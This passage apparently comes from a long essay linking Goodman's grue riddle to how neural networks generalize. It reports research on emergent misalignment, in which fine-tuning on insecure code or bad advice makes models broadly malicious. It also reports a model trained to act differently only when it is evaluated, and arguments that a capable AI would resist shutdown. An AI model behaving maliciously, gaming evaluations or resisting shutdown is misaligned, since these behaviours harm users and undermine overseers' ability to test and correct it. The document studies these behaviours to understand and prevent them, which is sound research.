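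On new sentences of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested cases where a shortcut fails. The shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first, so it wrongly treats "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, while guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers think training can reach many equally good solutions, which makes the choice between them "essentially arbitrary".

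According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues showed that the copies that use syntax and those that use the shortcut occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

### When seeds agree and when they split

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the training data can determine whether networks trained with different random seeds learn the same rule. Their networks learned to turn statements into questions. "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?", which fits two rules. The *linear* rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the *hierarchical* rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for "The dog that can swim will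 bark". The hierarchical rule gives the correct English question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

The training questions did not distinguish the two rules. The networks also practised copying statements, and the researchers varied which statements they copied. With no copying, or with statements whose extra clauses all came at the end, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When a clause interrupted every copied statement between its subject and its verb, the seeds strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. With a mixture of the two kinds of statement, some seeds learned one rule and some the other. Others never settled on either rule, and their accuracy on the unseen kind of question rose and fell throughout training, although they answered the familiar kind perfectly.

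Every run that settled scored either 0% or 100% on the unseen questions. An average of such scores is misleading, because if half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, the mean is 50%, which is far from every run's score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split in networks trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers, with high-scoring and low-scoring groups at many model sizes.

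The variety of the copied statements also affected what the networks learned. With fewer than five sentence structures, the networks memorized the structures and couldn't extend the rule to new ones. With five to twenty, training was unstable, and with fifty or more it reliably produced the hierarchical rule.

A network's architecture can rule out one rule, but the random seed can still affect which of the remaining rules it learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules: accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or accept only strings whose parentheses are properly nested. The string "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule.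 Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings, and two-layer networks leaned more toward nesting than three-layer networks did.

Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a network had learned without testing it on any string where the rules disagree. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism, which controls how much each symbol influences the result, tracked the points where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on unseen strings. But when the researchers switched these parts off, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule, so a feature can predict which rule a network follows without causing the network to follow it.

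### Evidence from pretraining

McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, and suspected that repeating the *pretraining*, the long initial training on general data, would produce even more variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports an experiment that repeated the pretraining with 278 small Transformers. Each network learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never received the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning problem used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

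All 278 networks had pretraining losses within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks reached 30%, and 216 did no better than the level the researchers treat as failure. A low pretraining loss was little help in finding those 15, since only two of them were among the 27 networks with the lowest loss. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the networks fourteen times each. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in networks near the borderline between success and failure.

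There is less evidence about language models trained on real text. Researchers have pretrained the public Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and *PolyPythias* (2025) concludes from these runs that language modelling is largely stable, with some exceptions. But Yang and Park fine-tuned two of the sizes on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts in a way the training had not. Accuracy ranged across seeds from 21% to 32% for the model with 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% for the one with 410 million. The two findings are compatible, because models can be equally good at ordinary prediction and still differ on kinds of question their training didn't cover.

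Both models are tiny by current standards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare seeds even when fine-tuning large models, because doing so is expensive, and it uses three seeds itself. Nobody has run anything like the 278-network experiment on a leading commercial model. A company usually releases one trained model, and tests of that model can't show what a different seed would have produced.

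### Stable, coding-dependent and intended choices

Even if networks trained from every seed choose the same goal, that goal may be a bad one, and the choice may reflect only the way engineers coded the inputs.

| Case | Do the runs agree? | Does the choice depend on the coding? | Is it the intended choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT copies on passive sentences | yes | not tested | no |
| Questions, after copying only interrupted statements | mostly | not tested | yes |
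| Maze agents, green line or yellow gem | no | probably | only for some agents |
| Linear model of the stones | yes | yes | only if colour is the stronger feature |

The BERT copies agree almost perfectly on passive sentences, but their shared answer is wrong. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply that the student stopped the doctor, yet no copy got more than 4% of such cases right. Comparing retrained copies would not have revealed this mistake, because they all make it. The maze agents, however, disagree about the green line, which shows that their training left the goal ambiguous. Comparing a few seeds is therefore an easy way to look for ambiguity, as long as someone tests the right inputs, since the red line would have revealed much less than the green one.

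A choice can also be stable and still depend on how the inputs are coded. The linear model of green and grue stones gives the same answer every time, but rescaling one feature reverses that answer. In the maze, the influence of the coding is only inferred from the pattern of choices, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the colours of the objects and backgrounds but always used red, green and blue channels. Retraining the agents on pictures with a separate channel for yellow would test this influence directly.

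### How the views fare

Goodman's rules favour neither "yellow" nor "line", just as they favour neither the coin nor the end of the level, so the maze doesn't count for or against his view. BERT is a harder case for anyone who hopes that a network will learn good habits of projection from text. It had learned from a great deal of writing by people, who constantly rely on the difference between who visited and who was visited, but most of the fine-tuned copies still followed the shortcut.

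The cities are a fair test of the natural-kinds view, because they have a true map for different learners to find. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park supplied each city's real coordinates inside the network, and accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 17% to 90%. When they supplied the coordinates in shuffled order, accuracy stayed at 17%. A network that has the real structure generalizes well, as we'd expect on this view. But most of the 278 networks didn't find that structure in a usable form, although they all learned from the same world. This counts against the convergence that Wentworth and Lorell expect, at least for small networks. The red and green channels are an even clearer problem, because no division among objects in the maze corresponds to them.

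If simplicity alone determined which rule a network learns, every run would learn the simplest rule that fits the data. But runs with different seeds learned different rules, so this can't be right unless the simplest rule varies with the seed. Li and colleagues also found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that researchers often use to encourage simpler solutions, favoured nesting in networks with two layers and counting in networks with one or three. No single ranking of the two rules by length could predict both results. The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that simplicity only affects how likely a network is to learn each rule. If two rules are about equally simple for a given network, we should expect some seeds to learn one and some the other.

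If networks with the same features learned different goals, that would count against the view that a learner's own features determine its goal. Different results from different seeds don't count against it, because each run forms its own features. Yang and Park tested the idea by *distillation*, training one network to imitate another. When they trained two poor networks to copy the internal activity of a good one, accuracy on the mixed problems rose to 28% and 27%. When they trained the poor networks to copy the good one's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%. This is strong evidence that the seed has its effect through the features, although the gain was far smaller than the gain from the true coordinates.

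Still, the BERT copies started with identical features and ended up generalizing very differently. Fine-tuning changed those features, so a network's initial features don't always determine how it generalizes. BERT may have been near a borderline on this task, which could explain why the fine-tuning seed mattered so much for it and so little for most of the city networks, but nobody has tested this.

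These results are consistent with the view that no choice is neutral, which implies only that some bias will decide between the hypotheses, not which bias. But the copied statements complicate the accompanying advice to collect evidence from cases where the hypotheses disagree. The statements contained no questions, so they couldn't contradict either rule about questions, yet they determined which rule the networks learned. Designers who look only for examples that separate two goals may overlook other training data that favours one of them.

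## Do features learned earlier decide what a new goal becomes?

The hundred copies of BERT began fine-tuning with identical features and still learned different rules, so a network's early features don't fully determine what it learns later, though they may determine much of it. Engineers often fine-tune a language model on a few thousand examples after it has formed its features on a vast amount of text. If those features govern how the model generalizes from the new examples, a researcher who knows them should be able to predict how training on a narrow task will affect the model's behavior in other situations. Changing the features, or limiting how training can use them, should also change how the model generalizes from the same examples.

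*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes two explanations of why training on a narrow task also changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. On the *inference* account, the model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of author produced them, and draws on a representation of that author that it uses in every context. On the *accumulation* account, training changes whatever serves the narrow task, and some of those changes affect unrelated behaviour as a by-product.

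### From insecure code to general malice

The best-known case of narrow training that changes a model's behavior on unrelated tasks is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf, 20% of its answers were malicious on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% were malicious on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

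As a control, they fine-tuned the model on the same kind of flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This favours the inference account, because a teacher who writes flawed code on request needn't be malicious. But the contrast may not hold for every model. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found that 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

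In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In each subject, they trained GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong ones produced slightly more than the obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained to give bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

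These controls count against a simple version of the accumulation account. Training on correct answers also changes the weights, but it didn't make the model malicious. The loss of earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation either, because Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained.

Still, some of the harm looks like a by-product. Wang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on harmless human-written text made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more.

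Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured size of the effect also depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They compared eight open models and thirteen sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall rates of misaligned answers could misbehave in very different ways. We should therefore compare rates only within a single experiment.

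### Characters the model already had

Wang and colleagues looked for features that could explain the spread. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining so that it would pick out features the model had formed before any fine-tuning.

They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They tested each one by *steering*, which means adding the feature to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, without changing the weights. Ten features made the original model misaligned when added and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

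The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Several others respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had chosen the feature partly for being more active in misaligned models.

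Training on mixtures of good and bad data gave a stronger result. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model's measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. To learn where these came from, they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with the features that controlled misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Steering previously well-behaved models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

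This kind of search can only show which documents resemble a feature. Showing that pretraining shapes later behaviour requires changing the pretraining. Tice and colleagues did this in 2026 by adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to one model's pretraining text and more descriptions of well-behaved ones to another's. The finished assistant behaved worse in the first case and better in the second. Text written by people may therefore pass on some of the habits of projection that Goodman relied on, but it also passes on bad behaviour from fiction.

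### Why the broader lesson wins

A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money and behave well otherwise. This narrow rule fits the training data as well as general malice does, but models often learn something closer to the latter. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability.

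In the linear model of green and grue stones, the stronger feature decided which rule the model learned, and the same may happen in a language model. If it already has a strong feature for malicious characters and only a weak one for characters who are malicious about money alone, training would favour the broad rule.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get a different result by varying the schedule for the size of the training steps. No run fitted the bad financial advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. But they tried only a few schedules, with one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution might exist that these runs missed.

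In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, generalize the inference account. They argue that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question.

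In its strictest form, fine-tuning works like updating probabilities on evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has three hypotheses about the assistant's character, with the starting probabilities in the table. The honest character writes insecure code in one of every thousand answers, and the other two characters do so in half of theirs.

| Character | At the start | After one insecure answer | After two |
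|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98.9% | 15.2% | 0.04% |
| Malicious | 1% | 77.1% | 90.9% |
| Honest except about code | 0.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |

The honest character soon becomes very improbable. But the malicious character remains ten times as probable as the one who is honest except about code, however many insecure answers the model sees, because both are equally likely to give those answers. The choice between them depends entirely on the starting odds, as it did for green and grue emeralds. If text contains many villains and few people who are dishonest only about code, the model will learn the broad lesson.

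The table also shows why changing the request can matter so much. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters will write it, so the probabilities do not change. Researchers use this in *inoculation prompting*, where they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training example. The resulting model does not become broadly misaligned.

Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues described a stranger case, which they called *weird generalization*. After they trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention that it gave the number of American states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The training examples fitted "use old bird names" and "speak as someone from the nineteenth century" equally well. Since old bird names have nothing to do with harm, a loss of safety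 training can't easily explain this result.

The persona account has a weakness that resembles Goodman's problem. After seeing almost any pattern of behaviour, someone can think of a character who would show it. Insecure code might fit a malicious, sarcastic or incompetent character, and each would behave differently elsewhere. To predict which one the model will adopt, we would need to know how likely each was before the training, and nobody can yet measure that directly.

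Features offer a partial substitute. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on obviously wrong answers increased the activity of a feature for sarcasm in fiction more than training on subtly wrong ones did, and the resulting models gave more absurd or satirical replies. These results fit the account well, though the comparison used only one random seed per dataset.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They argue that training tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also expect that much more later training could teach a model to pursue goals without drawing on any character. The account does not cover the agents that ran past coins and chose between coloured lines, because those agents had no characters to draw on.

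### Changing the features and keeping the data

The most direct test is to train on the same examples while limiting what training can do with chosen features. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) described one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a related method in *BLOCK-EM*, and their experiments come closest to showing what the features contribute.

They began with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and a copy of it that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. By comparing the two and steering each of them, they identified 20 features that could both cause misalignment and repair it. They then went back to the original model and trained it again on the same advice, with an extra term in the loss:

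total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is zero unless one of the 20 features moves in the harmful direction from its level in the original model. If it does, the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

With λ at zero, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Raising λ to 1,000 cut this to 21%. Raising it to 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers at that setting were incoherent. Freezing the later layers of the network as well nearly eliminated the incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

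The same 20 features, or nearly the same ones, also worked for bad advice about health, law, careers, education and cars. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested these five kinds of training data and flawed code, and misalignment fell by 93% on average. The models gave the bad advice or code they had been trained to give only about 4% less often than before.

Two networks learned from the same examples and fitted them almost equally well, but one became broadly malicious and the other mostly didn't, so the training data alone didn't determine their behaviour. There is a narrow solution that fits the examples with little broader malice, but ordinary training misses it because of how training uses features the model already has.

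Two things limit this conclusion. First, the researchers found the features by producing a misaligned model, so they had to see the bad generalization before they could prevent it. Second, the misalignment gradually returned when they trained for longer. A new search found other features in the same layer that could also control it, so the original 20 were the easiest route to general malice but not the only one. Blocking the additional features as well kept the rate of misalignment lower.

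Nadaf ran a more drastic version of the test and identified the features before any misaligned model was involved. He ran the same answer through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. He summarized these differences as a small set of directions, which he removed from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning.

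Removing the persona directions cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results suggest that the model already had the features needed for broad misalignment before it was fine-tuned on bad advice.

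But with those directions removed, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, whereas the models in *BLOCK-EM* learned the narrow behavior without extending it to other situations. Nadaf's result therefore shows that the narrow behavior depends on these directions, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would have generalized from that behavior. The result also comes from a single model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the directions may have formed after pretraining.

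Other ways of intervening have been less successful. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training counteracting the steering. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that steering during fine-tuning only partly suppressed the trait the model learned from the data. Both findings rest on single runs. They suggest that knowing which feature matters is not enough to control what the model learns, because training can adjust to the intervention.

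There is also some doubt about how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo nearly all the misalignment in GPT-4o, which made it look as if a character had been switched on and could be switched off again. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery in other models, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the answers. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The paper also found little evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. GPT-4o's recovery may have had a different cause, but the result is a reason for caution about explanations that rely on a single feature.

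### Predicting behaviour from the inside

If features determine how a lesson generalises, they should help to predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Before any narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it processed each test question. From these recordings they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers to the different questions would be after fine-tuning. That is useful but leaves at least half of the variation unexplained, and the fine-tuning data must account for some of the rest.

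A researcher looking for features that predict a network's behaviour faces Goodman's problem again, because many features may predict it equally well on familiar inputs but give different predictions on new ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing the features that the network uses to produce its answers.

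In one task used by Huang and colleagues, a language model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had identified the steps a model takes to solve this and where it stores the intermediate results. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they copy the result it stores for that question into the model while it is working on an old one. If the model's answer changes as it should, they predict that it will get the new question right.

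They compared this method with a common alternative, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity at the last word of the question. The score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Prices given in | Classifier on the last word | Copying the stored result |
|---|---|---|
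| The familiar format | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| A different currency format | 0.627 | 0.856 |

The classifier did better than the copying method on familiar questions. When the researchers changed the currency format, the classifier did little better than guessing, while the copying method's performance fell much less. The copying method did best in eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

This is good evidence that interventions can separate features that ordinary observation can't. That matters because some features in Li and colleagues' experiments with parentheses predicted a network's rule without causing it. But Huang and colleagues predicted only whether an answer would be correct, on tasks with known answers. When a system pursues the wrong goal, designers need to know what it will do instead. They would also need to know the steps it takes to choose its actions, and nobody has worked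 these out for the goals of a large language model.

### A feature for being tested

"Grue" is an odd predicate for people because its definition mentions whether anyone has examined a thing. Stones look the same whether or not a gemologist has examined them, and people seldom need a word that combines a stone's colour with its history of inspection. Tests of language models, however, often have a recognizable style, and a model's pretraining data may include descriptions of such tests. The model may therefore already have a feature for "this is a test".

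Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025) that shows a model acting on this distinction. The researchers trained a version of Llama Nemotron, an open model, on documents that described it as adding type hints to Python code only when it is being evaluated. Type hints are optional labels for the kind of value a variable holds. After training, the model added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

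The rule has the same form as grue. An evaluator who saw type hints in every test would naturally but wrongly expect them in ordinary use too. However, type hints are harmless. The researchers also put the rule into the training documents, so the experiment shows that a model can follow such a rule, not that ordinary training tends to produce one.

Simply having a feature for tests does not make a model behave differently outside them. That depends partly on how strong the feature is, as another small calculation shows. Suppose a linear model should always give the output 1, which stands for behaving well. It has two features: a constant, which is always 1, and a test feature, which is b during tests and 0 otherwise. Every training example is a test. If the weights start at zero, the output outside tests will be

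1/(1 + b²)

When b is ½, this is 0.8, so most of the good behaviour carries over. When b is 2, it is 0.2, because the model has tied most of its good behaviour to being tested. The training loss is zero in both cases.

Designers can change this result by adding examples that the model takes for ordinary use. The constant alone then has to produce the output 1 on those examples, so the weight on the test feature falls to zero whatever the value of b. But if the model recognizes them as tests, they add nothing to the examples it already had.

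## Does an answer for beliefs carry over to goals?

Philosophers developed their answers to Goodman's riddle for predictions, and even a good answer might not help with goals. For example, a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test need not have any false beliefs. Its beliefs about what its designers want may be entirely accurate, and it may still do something else.

### How observation corrects a predictor

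A gemologist who projects "grue" will be wrong about the first green emerald she examines after t, and if she switches to a version of "grue" with a later date, she may be wrong again. But using Solomonoff's prior limits how often this can happen.

Suppose she always predicts the colour with more weight behind it. Whenever she is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belongs to hypotheses that she must now discard. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, so after m mistakes no more than 2^(−m) is left. If the true hypothesis takes K bits, its weight is 2^(−K), and she never discards it. Therefore

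2^(−K) ≤ 2^(−m), so m ≤ K

In the earlier example, "all emeralds are green" took 10 bits in English and 30 in the grue language. An English speaker who reasons this way will make at most 10 mistakes about emeralds, and a grue speaker at most 30, however many emeralds they examine.

Solomonoff proved a similar result for observations that are partly random. Let pₙ be the true probability that the nth bit is a one, given the bits before it, and let qₙ be the probability that his method assigns. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the expected total of (qₙ − pₙ)² over all n is no greater than the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution, so the total is finite even if the observations never end. The result requires that some program can calculate the true probabilities, an assumption that *The New AI* calls "apparently harmless".

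*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still lists grue as an unsolved problem for Solomonoff's theory. The error bound limits the number of mistakes that a bad choice of language can cause, but it doesn't solve the problem. It doesn't predict when the mistakes will happen or how much harm each will do, and it doesn't help with regions that are never observed.

### Why no observation refutes a goal

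Nothing comparable happened to the agent that ran past the coin. It made no prediction that the coin's new position contradicted, and a more accurate picture of the level would only have helped it reach the end faster. The agent that followed its partner through the wrong spheres kept following even though it could observe that it was losing reward. If a system is pursuing the wrong goal, it can learn what its designers wanted without changing that goal. Only further training changes the goal, and only if the training includes cases where the two goals call for different behaviour.

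Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains why a system seems unable to learn a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself that its queen was valuable, because keeping the queen usually helped it win. It could learn this because it had winning as a standard for judging the queen's value. If it also adjusted the goal of winning to meet some further standard, that standard would be its real final goal. Petersen traces the argument to Aristotle and Hume.

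In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this asymmetry between beliefs and goals to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous. He argues that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like and how to find out about it, and that training pushes a system toward that answer because "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. But many goals are internally consistent, and reality does not hit back at a goal that agrees with the training loss on the cases tested and departs from it elsewhere. He concludes that a system's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment.

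Soares makes the same argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He compares general competence to a well that learners slide into, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. The goals they use this competence for are a "free parameter", and nothing pulls those goals as strongly toward what the designers want. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people hunger and sexual desire rather than the aim of having descendants. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

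The contrast between beliefs and goals is less sharp than this suggests. After training stops, new observations don't correct the beliefs stored in a network's weights either. The contrast applies to systems that keep learning from their own predictions, because they can measure their error against each new observation, while someone has to supply any correction to the goal.

Observations are also a poor check on some beliefs. Steven Byrnes points out in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that a computer can perfectly judge a chess game or a formal proof, but not a claim in moral philosophy, macroeconomics or military strategy. He thinks people make progress in such fields partly through discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together. A system without that sense might keep false beliefs about these fields for a long time.

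### Goals built from concepts that observation corrects

One reply is that goals and beliefs share concepts. An agent that wants coins needs a concept of a coin, and may use the same one to predict what happens around it. If the concept wrongly includes bottle caps, failed predictions can lead the agent to correct it, which also makes the goal more accurate.

Petersen discusses an extreme example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's goal is to realize the values written in a sealed envelope. The AI's guesses about the contents are ordinary beliefs, so evidence can correct them without changing the goal. An AI with an abstract goal can therefore have a great deal to learn about what that goal requires.

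In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith develops the reply against Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. A language model has to understand human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in its training to predict text. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. Natural selection could not use a concept of genetic fitness to shape human motives in this way, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith admits that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

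The linear model of green and grue stones shows why it matters that the concepts come early. With the features ½c and g, the model learned to reject late green stones. Suppose practice in prediction makes the colour feature four times as strong, from ½c to 2c.

| When the colour feature becomes stronger | Output for a late green stone |
|---|---|
| Never | −0.6 |
| After the model has learned its goal, with its weights left alone | 0 |
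| Before the model learns its goal | +0.6 |

If the feature becomes stronger afterwards, the model stops rejecting late green stones but doesn't accept them, because it still gives grueness the weight it learned earlier. If the better concept comes first, the same training examples produce a goal close to the intended one.

Carlsmith's argument therefore requires that the intended concept is already strong when the goal forms, and that the goal keeps using that concept as the concept improves, instead of an early copy. Even then, having better concepts doesn't determine which one becomes the goal. As the coin agent learns more about its world, its concepts of a coin and of the end of a level can both improve, and it can keep pursuing the wrong one with greater accuracy.

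Yudkowsky and Soares need different assumptions. Training must leave the system's goal undetermined or give it a bad one, and the system must later become much more capable in situations its training didn't cover. Soares adds that greater capability will tend to break earlier safeguards. For example, a system that understands how to achieve its goal will see that being shut down would prevent it from doing so.

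Carlsmith also disputes how accurate the goal has to be. He accepts that a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous if a very powerful system pursued it to the limit. But he thinks designers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that systems could do this reliably even if their motives were strange. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough for ordinary use even though some altered pictures would fool it but not a person. He complains that pessimists count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but ignore good behaviour. Still, he expects the motives of AI systems to remain rather alien, and he finds the prospect of relying on them alarming.

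Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. This seems right. While people keep checking a system's behaviour and retraining it, they partly correct its goals, as observations correct its predictions. A system that learns a great deal by itself will still correct its beliefs, but not its goal.

### Opposite goals with the same behaviour

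The two hypotheses in Goodman's riddle fit the same past observations but predict different future ones, whereas two different accounts of a system's goal can agree on everything the system will ever do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for an observer who tries to infer what a person wants from her behavior.

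They describe a person with two functions. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, a complete list of what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of her skill, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) is her policy. For any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward, so every reward function is part of some pair that fits.

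Imagine a woman who sets her alarm for six every evening, and every morning switches it off and goes back to sleep. Let R be 1 for each of these two actions and 0 for the alternatives. Here are five accounts of her behaviour, all of which fit it perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper who believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| R: to set the alarm and then sleep | Always takes the best action | Leave her in bed |
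| −R | Always takes the worst action | Hide the alarm, then get her up |
| Nothing | Follows this routine whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| To go running | Plans well, but gives in to comfort in the morning | Get her up |
| Not to go running | Plans against her own wishes, except that she gives in to them in the morning | Keep her in bed |

Most people would choose the fourth account. More observations can't show that this choice is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. They also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if a helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

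A preference for simple accounts favors the strange ones. Every account that fits contains the whole policy, since applying the planner to the reward recovers it, so no account can be much shorter than the policy. The first three can be almost as short as the policy, because a brief recipe produces each of them from it. The fourth must also specify how strongly comfort tempts her and when.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's policy requires 1,000 bits, each recipe adds 20, and the facts about her biases add 200. The prior odds in favour of each of the first three accounts over the fourth are then 2^180 to 1. Simplicity also barely separates the fourth account from the fifth, because the fifth only puts a minus sign in front of the fourth's reward and planner, which adds a few bits.

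Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange accounts are close to the minimum length, but they only conjecture that the reasonable one is longer. They support the conjecture by pointing out how much detail the reasonable account has to include. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to explain such differences. They also note that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving a person's wishes from her behaviour.

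The result depends on the language, as it did with emeralds. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable account is written as just "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those in which the recipes are short.

They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share such assumptions, which they can't have derived from behaviour alone. Lewis's principle of charity, which favoured interpretations that give people sensible wishes, is one such assumption.

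The definition of a learned goal also contains such an assumption, namely that a system is trying to get what it competently brings about. The test Langosco and colleagues use to identify a mistaken goal contains one too, and they admit that it is generally hard to choose suitable starting probabilities for the possible goals.

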